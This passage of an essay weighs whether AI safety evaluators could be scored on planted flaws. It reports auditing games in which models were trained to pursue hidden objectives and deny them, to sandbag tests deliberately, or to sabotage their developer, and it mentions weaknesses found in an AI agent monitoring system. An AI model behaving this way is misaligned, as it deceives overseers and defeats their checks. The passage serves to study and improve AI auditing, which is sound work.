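The evaluators also get very different amounts of time and freedom. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce gets six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning, but OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked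 for and what OpenAI declined.

Transluce says the pilot is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that level of access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise, but he welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let evaluators in.

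### How much a developer can remove

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

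These rights protect METR's honesty quite well, since readers know roughly what is missing, but they don't let readers judge METR's skill. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. It would be especially useful here to know whether a second evaluator would reach the same conclusion, but outsiders can't check without the evidence.

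Apollo's agreement has similar protections. According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't formally confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the other three evaluators did the same, the committee could compare all four, even if the public cannot, and ask about any disagreements.

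But it would still compare answers to different questions. Suppose Transluce reports that OpenAI's tests miss some kinds of deception, while Apollo reports that it found no model working against its developer. Both could be right, because a test can have gaps that no model has exploited, yet Transluce might look like the stricter evaluator. METR and Apollo probably offer the best chance of a real comparison. METR will search one very large training run for misbehaviour, and Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer. If OpenAI gave both the same run, their findings would overlap enough to compare.

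### Cases in which two evaluators examined the same model

Evaluators have often worked on the same model but rarely answered the same question about it. In 2024, the British government's evaluator and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, came close when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Each ran its own tests, and they published the results in a joint report. This shows that two evaluators can get access to the same unreleased model at about the same time. But because their tests differed, a difference in results would not have shown which institute was better at testing.

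OpenAI has since brought in larger groups of outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs, and gave its o3 model as an example. Outside assessments of GPT-5 covered subjects including long unsupervised tasks, scheming, laboratory work and hacking. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. This probably reveals more kinds of problem than having several teams run the same test, but it doesn't measure how often evaluators agree.

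The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. METR's *Updates* include a summary, dated 26 June, of its pre-release evaluation. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its own tests of the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR's research has historically focused on what AI agents can do. A finding that a model can complete long tasks neither supports nor contradicts a finding about whether it deceives people.

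In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that models trained to reason before answering generally held up well against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic remarked that no single research team could explore all the ways to design such tests. Two competent evaluators can therefore get different results simply because they searched in different places. A fair comparison between them would need either a narrow question or enough planted flaws for luck to average out.

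The most detailed disagreements on record are between an evaluator and a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found the evidence inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any major field.

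A simple agreement rate would count this review as a match and omit its most useful part. The review would also be hard to repeat fairly, because a second evaluator with only Anthropic's report wouldn't have METR's test results and might reach the opposite conclusion without being less competent.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's next report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Part of the dispute was about wording. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of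 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anyone measuring agreement would have to decide in advance whether "less than two" and "roughly two" count as the same answer.

### Estimating missed flaws from two separate searches

Overlapping work could reveal error rates even without planted flaws. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose two evaluators, Cedar and Elm, search the same system separately. Cedar finds 12 real flaws and Elm finds 10, and six flaws appear in both sets. Cedar found six of Elm's 10 flaws, which suggests that it detects about 60% of flaws. Elm found six of Cedar's 12, which suggests about 50%. If Cedar's 12 flaws are about 60% of the total, the system has about 20. The two evaluators found 16 between them, so both missed about four.

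The estimate is too optimistic if the evaluators share a blind spot. If there were ten more flaws that neither evaluator's methods could reveal, their true detection rates would be 40% and 33%. Cedar would still rank higher, so the method is better at ranking evaluators than at showing how far to trust them. The method also treats every flaw as equally serious, and an evaluator that found only the most dangerous ones might reasonably object.

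In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had a chance to make this kind of estimate. According to METR, one employee from each spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and they found several new ones. Because they worked as a team, we can't tell from their results how many weaknesses either would have missed alone. Teamwork may well have been the better way to help OpenAI. But if they had searched separately for even the first week, they could have estimated how many weaknesses remained unfound, which OpenAI would presumably also have liked to know.

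### What evaluators ask of developers

The evaluators' own proposals are mostly about working conditions. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 people, including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, called on all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators. All signed in a personal capacity. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, control over their own reports, and protection from retaliation. They also want developers to limit redactions to a few purposes, such as protecting security, privacy and critical intellectual property.

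Even under these limits, Anthropic might have been able to withhold the evidence in METR's November report. It could argue that information capable of speeding up its competitors is critical intellectual property, and a reader without the evidence couldn't tell whether this was true.

One of the letter's conditions is directly relevant to scoring. The signatories want each developer to embed several evaluators and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees. If evaluators did this regularly, outsiders would learn which ones tended to find problems that others had missed. But the condition calls for several evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", so a developer could meet it by giving each evaluator a different area. OpenAI's agreements come close to this. The disclosures would be informative only if at least two evaluators worked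 on the same question with the same access.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the Forum publishes. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as covering independence, access and transparency, and notes that METR staff contributed to it. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among its first users. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This would let readers see, for example, whether an evaluator that found nothing had six weeks or four months. AEF-1 therefore removes one of the main obstacles to fair scoring, which is that outsiders don't know how much access each evaluator had. But an evaluator could meet all of AEF-1's requirements and still miss most of a model's flaws.

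Apollo's proposal goes further towards scoring, though Apollo doesn't present it that way. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers and report the results publicly. At OpenAI it will assess four such claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developer.
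- Demanding tests do not provoke them into doing so.
- They have not tried to do so while working inside the company.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Some of these claims can later turn out to be false. If Apollo accepts that no model has tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use, a single log found a year later could prove it wrong. A second evaluator could overturn a verdict on the second claim by designing a test that provokes the behaviour. After enough such verdicts, Apollo would begin to build a public track record, though a lopsided one, because new evidence can refute "this never happened" but cannot fully confirm it.

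Cotra is sceptical of building evaluation around claims at this stage, because companies' statements about safety are still too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence about whatever seems most worrying. That may be what the science needs now, but an investigator who follows unexpected leads is hard to score, because nobody wrote down the right answer beforehand. If the field does only open-ended investigation, it will be hard to tell which investigators are good at it, so a few precise claims in each assessment seem worth having.

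None of these proposals would require evaluators to publish detection or false alarm rates. It would be unfair to read much into this omission from the Forum's letter, which makes demands of developers, who control access and were about to sign contracts. Scores for evaluators would have been out of place there. But AEF-1 doesn't cover accuracy either, even though it is a standard evaluators wrote for their own work and could have included it.

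### Explanations other than self-interest

Evaluators have several ordinary reasons for never having organised a comparison, the most obvious being that developers control access to the models. Transluce cannot decide on its own to run a second evaluator's tests on OpenAI's unreleased model, and METR cannot show a rival the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's confidentiality rules cover its relationships with developers as well as their models, so it might sometimes be unable to explain why it was unavailable for a test.

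But access can't be the whole explanation, because some capable models are free to download. METR's progress report lists evaluations of two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators could alter copies of such models and use them to test one another without asking any developer.

Staff time is a better explanation for that gap. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. METR said in an early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that hiring would partly determine how much evaluation it could do without neglecting research. A comparison might take its organiser months, and most of the benefit would go to insurers, governments and others who rely on evaluations. Each evaluator could therefore sincerely want a comparison but leave someone else to run it.

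This excuse is getting weaker as funding grows. Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend at least $2 billion between them, and 0.1% of that, $2 million, would pay several researchers for a year. Experienced people will stay scarce for longer than money, so it would help to design a test that takes days rather than months.

Secret test material also makes results hard for outsiders to check. Evaluators have reason to keep their questions private, because developers may train models on published ones, deliberately or by accident, and the questions then stop measuring anything. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes reports that depend on a developer's secrets from reports that depend on the evaluator's, and puts METR's and UK AISI's tests of dangerous abilities in the second group. Head-to-head scoring is still possible with secret tests, since each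 evaluator could run its own on the organiser's models and submit only its verdicts.

Shlegeris also argues that developers share less when a report makes it easy to compare them with their competitors. He describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately hard to use for such comparisons. His argument is a good reason not to rank developers in a report that depends on their cooperation, but it applies much less to ranking evaluators, because two evaluators can examine the same developer without revealing how it compares with others.

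Finally, evaluators specialise. A test of biological risks would favour SecureBio over Goodfire and show little about either's general competence. Shlegeris adds that producing new facts about a model and judging a developer's evidence are such different skills that one organisation may not need to do both. Specialisation was a stronger reason against head-to-head scoring a few years ago than it is now. METR began by measuring what AI agents can do, but it has recently studied whether they take actions that nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. Apollo and Transluce work on closely related problems, so all three could take the same test without going far outside their fields.

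Together these reasons are enough to explain why nobody has scored AI evaluators, though evaluators may also be protecting themselves. METR has shown some willingness to publish unflattering facts about itself, disclosing in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models. It also offered early on to help governments and other auditors run the tests it designed, which a firm guarding its methods from rivals would be unlikely to do. To get a clearer answer, someone would have to offer evaluators a fair test without these obstacles and see who declined.

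### What an evaluator that charges developers nothing has to lose

The leading evaluators differ in how they are paid. Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay the market rate and refuses work where payment depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). A poor public score could therefore cost it fees. METR takes no money from developers, and Transluce is not accepting any for its OpenAI pilot, so a good reputation has to benefit them in other ways.

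Grants are the most visible return. In late 2025 METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A bad score probably wouldn't affect those commitments, but it could affect the next round. Some donors, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator, can judge METR's work for themselves. A general charitable foundation probably relies more on METR's reputation.

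METR would find access harder to replace, since developers bring in so few evaluators. Access also helps with recruitment and influence. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and the heads of METR and Apollo have both testified to the US Senate. Gyges argues that METR's free use of models is worth millions of dollars, and that accepting it undermines METR's claim to financial independence.

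How much an evaluator risks depends on how much it needs developers' goodwill. Shlegeris writes that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. METR could also survive on donations, but without those relationships it would lose the inside access that makes its recent reports unusual. By this reasoning, METR has more to lose from a poor score than Redwood does, even though neither would lose a paying customer.

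A good score could be worth more to METR than to an evaluator that charges fees. Gyges complains that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this. Anthropic would find it more embarrassing to drop an evaluator that had publicly found more flaws than its rivals. A strong result would also help METR answer the White House officials who think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies, provided the test included flaws a developer would have preferred to keep quiet.

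## Planted-flaw experiments that could score AI auditors

Head-to-head scoring of AI auditors is technically possible, and researchers have already built most of what it needs. Since 2025, several groups have trained a flaw into a model and tested whether people or AI agents who did not know what it was could find it. The groups wanted to improve auditing methods, so none ranked established evaluators against one another. But their results show how such a ranking could work and how easily it could mislead.

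### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. A red team, which set the challenge, trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human judges.

The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It trained Claude on fake paper abstracts, company memos and other documents that reported these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim, not just 47 separate habits. The red team also trained it not to admit any of this.

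To succeed, a team had to work out that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | Result | Work before the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal workings and its training data | Succeeded | 1.5 hours by one researcher |
| 2 | The same as team 1 | Succeeded | 31 researcher-hours |
| 3 | The model and its training data, but not the main tool for interpreting its internal workings | Succeeded | 10 researcher-hours |
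| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed | No discovery after more than 70 researcher-hours |

The three successful teams all found the fake documents, which made up 0.01% of the largest set of training text they received. They could then get the full list of behaviours by reading the documents or asking the model. Team 4 had no training data and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

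A ranking would put team 4 last by a wide margin, but nobody can tell from this result whether its members were less skilled. They came from outside Anthropic and had the kind of access that outside evaluators often get. Marks and colleagues believe that the team could have solved the game without the data, but had to search through far more possible explanations. In its summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

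Even the times of the three successful teams are hard to compare. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, but the organisers split it after a member in New York found the documents before most of the Californian members had woken up. That researcher used a tool for interpreting the model's internal workings and found the documents on the second prompt. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning would also have worked. With only one model to investigate, a lucky early guess could decide the contest. Because the game included no models without a planted flaw, it couldn't show whether any team tended to raise false alarms.

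### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute and the research non-profit FAR.AI, working with a researcher from Anthropic, included sound models in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their real ability, which could hide a dangerous skill from evaluators. The red team prepared two models that sandbagged on at least one test and three that did not. It gave two of the sound models harmless oddities, such as switching languages while reasoning, to see whether they would cause false alarms.

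A team of three or four people then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal workings. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| | Sandbagging models caught | Sound models wrongly flagged | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
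| First phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

On average, tossing a coin would have produced better results than the team's. In the first phase, the only model the team confidently recommended for release was one of the two sandbaggers. The second phase exposed that model, because training on a single correct example raised its scores sharply. But the team had become less suspicious of the other sandbagger, so the team's detection rate stayed at one in two.

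These numbers are too small to estimate how good the team was, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The red team was also trying to cause false alarms, so three out of three is probably a worse result than the same auditors would get in ordinary work.

The game suggests two improvements to head-to-head scoring. The first is to give one team more access in stages, which helps separate the value of access from the team's skill, although in this case the team also had more time. The second is a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate. To win this game, the team had to put each sandbagger at 90% or higher and each sound model at 50% or lower, so an honest estimate of 75% could never help it. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates.

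The UK AI Security Institute, an established evaluator, published a result in which the testers did worse than chance. This is some evidence that established evaluators will accept unflattering measurements, though no rival stood to gain from this one.

### Tests on more models

Anthropic has also tested a light version of the audit that it runs before releasing a model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic's work and two sound ones. An AI agent tested all five, and a researcher who reviewed its results classified every model correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

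This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample. An auditor that detects only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one that wrongly flags half of all sound models would still clear both one time in four.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is much larger. It covers 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for nearly 12,000 audits in total. The agent could submit ten guesses per audit, and only one had to be right.

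The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents would probably do better. Bricken and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an earlier agent solved Anthropic's original game 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

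The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone. An organiser's choice of how to plant the flaws could therefore change the results of a contest, even by accident.

The nearest thing to a long-running public contest is TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Competing research teams wrote software to detect trojans, hidden backdoors that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. NIST, the US standards institute, hosted the contest. Its *Trojan Detection Evaluation* explains that the organisers ran the software on models the teams had not seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. After each round, according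 to IARPA, evaluators analysed the conditions under which each detector worked.

TrojAI shows that a public body can score competing groups on secret material for years. But it scored software, which can examine many models unattended, whereas an evaluator such as METR also relies on its staff's judgment. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also admit in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that they had hoped to involve more of the wider research community. So a credible contest may attract few volunteers even if nobody has anything to hide.

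### How many planted flaws a fair comparison needs

Suppose one evaluator detects 90% of flaws and another detects 80%. Statisticians can estimate how many planted flaws each evaluator must examine for a test to show that difference reliably:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good evaluators. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 flaws per evaluator.

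If each evaluator were tested on only ten flaws, the worse one would come out ahead about 16% of the time and tie about 21% of the time. Larger gaps between evaluators are much easier to detect.

| True detection rates | Flaws needed per evaluator | Worse evaluator leads after ten flaws each | Tie after ten flaws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 | 16% | 21% |
| 90% and 70% | About 60 | 7% | 12% |
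| 90% and 50% | About 20 | 1% | 2% |

A small test can therefore identify a poor evaluator, but it can't rank several good ones. It could usually distinguish the strong and weak incumbents in the earlier example, whose detection rates were 90% and 50%.

Giving both evaluators the same flaws can reduce the number needed to compare them, because neither then faces a harder set. About 80 flaws are enough if the weaker evaluator never finds one that the stronger evaluator misses, but the organiser still needs about 200 if their misses are unrelated.

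The flaws must also differ from one another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each in four versions, and an auditor that never asks about AI regulation may miss that behaviour in all four. If results on the four versions have a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models provide only about as much information as 22 independent ones. Repeating each audit 16 times averages out chance variation in the agent's performance on a given model, but not the variation that comes from which behaviours the organisers happened to choose.

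The time required depends on how thoroughly each evaluator examines the models. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, 200 flawed models would take 6,400 hours, nearly four years of work for one person, and sound models would add more. The researcher in Anthropic's test of its own audit spent at most 24 minutes per model, or at most 80 hours for 200 models. But the saboteurs in that test weren't hiding, and an AI agent had done most of the searching.

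Buyers may not need this much certainty. A buyer who knew nothing else about the two evaluators and hired whichever found more of ten flaws, breaking ties with a coin toss, would choose the 90% evaluator about 73% of the time, a useful improvement on guessing. But the better evaluator could reasonably resent a public table that had a one-in-six chance of placing it second, and this noise gives it a reason to refuse.

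### Why false alarms need a score too

Suppose one evaluator catches 90% of flawed models but also flags 20% of sound ones, while another catches 80% and flags only 2% of sound ones. If they test 1,000 models, 100 of which have a serious flaw, the first evaluator correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 180, while the second correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 18. A table of detection rates would rank the first evaluator higher, although two-thirds of its warnings are false and developers would probably learn to ignore them.

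AuditBench's rule of ten guesses per model is reasonable for testing which tools help an agent, but it would reward guessing in a contest between organisations.

Measuring false alarms takes many sound models. An evaluator that clears all ten of the sound models it tests could still have a false alarm rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Telling a 5% rate from a 15% one takes about 140 sound models per evaluator, by the same formula as before.

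Organisers also need to be sure that their supposedly sound models have no flaws. In the test of Anthropic's own audit, one of the two supposedly sound models gave a clearly false and misleading report while monitoring another system. AuditBench likewise warns that agents may find problems already in the original model. An evaluator that reported such a problem would deserve credit, so someone has to review apparent false alarms before the scores are published.

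### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one. In Anthropic's game, the training data contained documents that described the flaw outright, which is unlikely to happen with an accidental flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, while an accidental flaw may be more spread out.

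But planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Red teams often train their models to keep the flaw secret, and a model with an accidental flaw may have had no such training. Taylor and colleagues add that if a model chose to sandbag, its written reasoning might show this, whereas their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it.

An evaluator that detects 80% of planted flaws might therefore detect far more or far fewer natural ones. Planting also seems to affect some evaluators more than others, which could distort a ranking. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the flaw from Anthropic's game in a different model, Llama 3.3. Two ways of prompting that had revealed the original model's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost always failed on the new one. An evaluator that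 relied on them might have done well in a contest using the original model and badly in one using Llama.

Careless planting can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 models from a public collection and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. The models' written reasoning had also become easy to distinguish from the original's. The researchers then planted the same flaws with a gentler training method. One tool for interpreting models' internal workings improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, which suggests that the damage had made the flaws harder to detect with that tool. A contest with damaged models could therefore penalise evaluators for using a good tool.

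Wang and colleagues recommend checking that each model shows the intended flaw, keeps its general abilities and still produces natural-looking output. None of the 11 earlier projects they compared fully reported chat quality. These checks would make planted flaws more realistic, though they can't prove that natural flaws look the same.

An organiser can also plant flaws using several methods and publish a separate score for each. If one evaluator leads on every method, its lead probably doesn't depend on a quirk of how the flaws were trained in. If the order changes from method to method, no single ranking is reliable.

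Evaluators can also be scored on some natural flaws. In a neighbouring field, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) scored five AI models on 24 known issues in a benchmark, a set of test questions for AI. The best model found 13 and all five together found 20. For AI models, a developer could give evaluators an old version in which it had since discovered a real flaw, as long as it had not yet told anyone about the flaw. Such cases would be few and limited to flaws that somebody eventually found, but they would show whether scores on planted flaws predict how well evaluators find real ones.

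The boundary between the two kinds is also somewhat blurred. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans" on their own by learning misleading patterns, such as always associating cows with grass, and that attackers may exploit these much like deliberate backdoors.

A low score on easy flaws is a warning even if the test is unrealistic, because an auditor that cannot catch a model openly sabotaging its developer is unlikely to catch one that hides what it is doing. A high score shows only that the auditor is ready for a harder test.

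### Evaluators that train for the test

If contracts depended on the scores, evaluators would study past tests and prepare for the flaws they expected. AuditBench's models and training data are public, so anyone could practise on them. Its researchers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models. That is normal when developing a method, but it would be unfair in a contest unless every competitor could do the same.

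TrojAI kept the test models secret and ran the teams' software itself. This is harder with human evaluators, who have to see a model to investigate it. Once they learn its flaw, the model can't be used to test them again, so each round needs new flaws.

An evaluator that prepared for the test by getting better at finding many kinds of hidden behaviour would be more useful to its clients. Anthropic compares its game to the capture-the-flag contests in which security specialists practise breaking into computer systems. But preparation does harm when the test is narrow. Reese and colleagues report that methods for detecting trojans in image recognition often failed on language models, and that adapting them took significant work. NIST warns on the contest's website that a score applies only to the set of models tested and doesn't show a detector's general quality. A table ranking AI evaluators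 would need the same warning, and probably separate scores for deception, sabotage and dangerous abilities.

### How far an evaluator could object that scores are unreliable

An established evaluator could fairly reject a ranking based on any of these experiments. The games with human auditors used too few models, and Anthropic's gave the teams unequal access. AuditBench and TrojAI tested tools or software rather than whole organisations. An established evaluator would have a sound objection to a contest with ten planted flaws and a published winner, even if it also had other motives for declining.

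The objection is much weaker against a test that only looks for large gaps between evaluators. About 20 varied flaws and a similar number of sound models could expose an evaluator that misses half of what its best rival finds, or one that flags almost everything. The organiser could publish broad bands with margins of error instead of a ranking. At 32 person-hours per model, 40 models would take about 1,300 hours, or roughly nine months of one person's time. That is a lot of time for a small non-profit to donate, but it would be a modest expense for a funder that wants to know which evaluators to trust.

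The same standard should apply to reputation, which buyers use now. Nobody has checked whether the best-known evaluators find more natural flaws than the others, so an incumbent that rejects planted flaws as unrealistic is asking buyers to rely on reputation, which has even less evidence behind it. The incumbent could show that its objection is sincere by saying how many flaws, what kinds and what access it would accept.

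## Forecasting tournaments and the experts who stayed out

Nobody has yet offered AI evaluators a fair test and counted who declined, but something similar has happened in political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has scored experts' predictions about world affairs since the 1980s. When he and the journalist Dan Gardner invited famous commentators to join a scored contest, more than 90% declined. Tetlock thinks the contest threatened their status. This is the most direct argument that established judges avoid scoring, though the evidence for their motives is much weaker than the evidence that they refused.

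### How Tetlock scored predictions

In Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the risk of war and the growth of emerging markets. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, so nobody was publicly embarrassed.

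From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the intelligence research agency that later started TrojAI, funded a contest in which five research teams estimated the probabilities of events such as a clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores, where lower is better. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

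A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If they really believe 70%, their expected score is 0.21. Saying 100% would raise it to 0.30 and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, so honesty gives the best (lowest) expected score. The sandbagging game had no scoring rule that rewarded honesty in this way.

Brier scores also penalise forecasts that are correct on average but uninformative. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, an evaluator that put the risk at 10% for every model would be right on average but would score 0.09. Alder, the imaginary evaluator that found nine out of ten flaws, would score about 0.01 if it said 100% for each model it flagged and 1% for the rest.

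### What the winners beat

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the contest. It beat the average forecast of untrained people working alone by 60% and the other research teams by 40%. Each year it put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. These forecasters stayed just as accurate the following year, which would be unlikely if they had merely been lucky.

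The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, as Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen wrote for Good Authority in 2015. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explained more carefully that the comparison was with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts bet points on future events, and that the margin of 25% or 30% came from a newspaper columnist's classified sources. Tetlock also acknowledged that the contest had not shown that superforecasters could beat large financial markets.

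### Why famous commentators declined

Tetlock argued that a famous expert's fans already expect a win, so the best plausible result is that the expert's reputation stays the same. Winter-Levy and Trefethen wrote that for established pundits a tournament "only introduces the risk of embarrassment". These arguments resemble the earlier point that a test can't raise buyers' opinion of an evaluator on average. But Tetlock also thinks that many pundits' forecasting skill is overrated. If so, testing them would lower opinions of them on average. An overrated AI evaluator would similarly lose funding on average if it were tested, even if donors funded it in proportion to its reputation.

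The main evidence beyond anecdote is how the commentators responded to the invitations. Tetlock recalled that many never replied, while others said they had no time or didn't make predictions. A few were willing to take part if they could be completely anonymous. Their condition fits the status argument well, because anonymity would protect their reputations without reducing the work. Tetlock didn't say how many people were invited, and Gardner had handled the correspondence.

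But they were fewer than 10% of those asked. The others may not have trusted a promise of anonymity, or may not have wanted to spend time on the questions. Tetlock's 284 experts did accept anonymous scoring, which suggests that publicity was an obstacle for less famous specialists, but the evidence that it was the main obstacle for the most famous ones is weak.

The economist Robin Hanson offered a different explanation in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011). He suspected that most people who pay to associate with prestigious academics care little about their accuracy. Some of Tetlock's own examples support this. In a closing session published by Edge, he described a television commentator who had predicted a surge for a presidential candidate and later admitted he had only wanted to encourage his own side. If audiences want loyalty or a good story, a commentator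 gains little from a good score and may refuse to be scored even if he doesn't fear a bad one.

Good scores for unknown forecasters didn't force the famous ones to compete, perhaps partly because famous forecasters' readers want more than accuracy. Tetlock compared Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who became a superforecaster, with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. Nobody knows how accurate Friedman is, because his predictions use words like "could" and "may". But his readers also want explanations and interesting questions, so they wouldn't replace him with Flack.

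An entrant's score therefore threatens an incumbent only if buyers want accuracy and see the entrant as a substitute. A developer that wants to find its model's flaws probably meets both conditions. A developer that mainly wants a trusted name on a clean report is more like a columnist's readers, to whom accuracy matters less.

### Scoring experts without their consent

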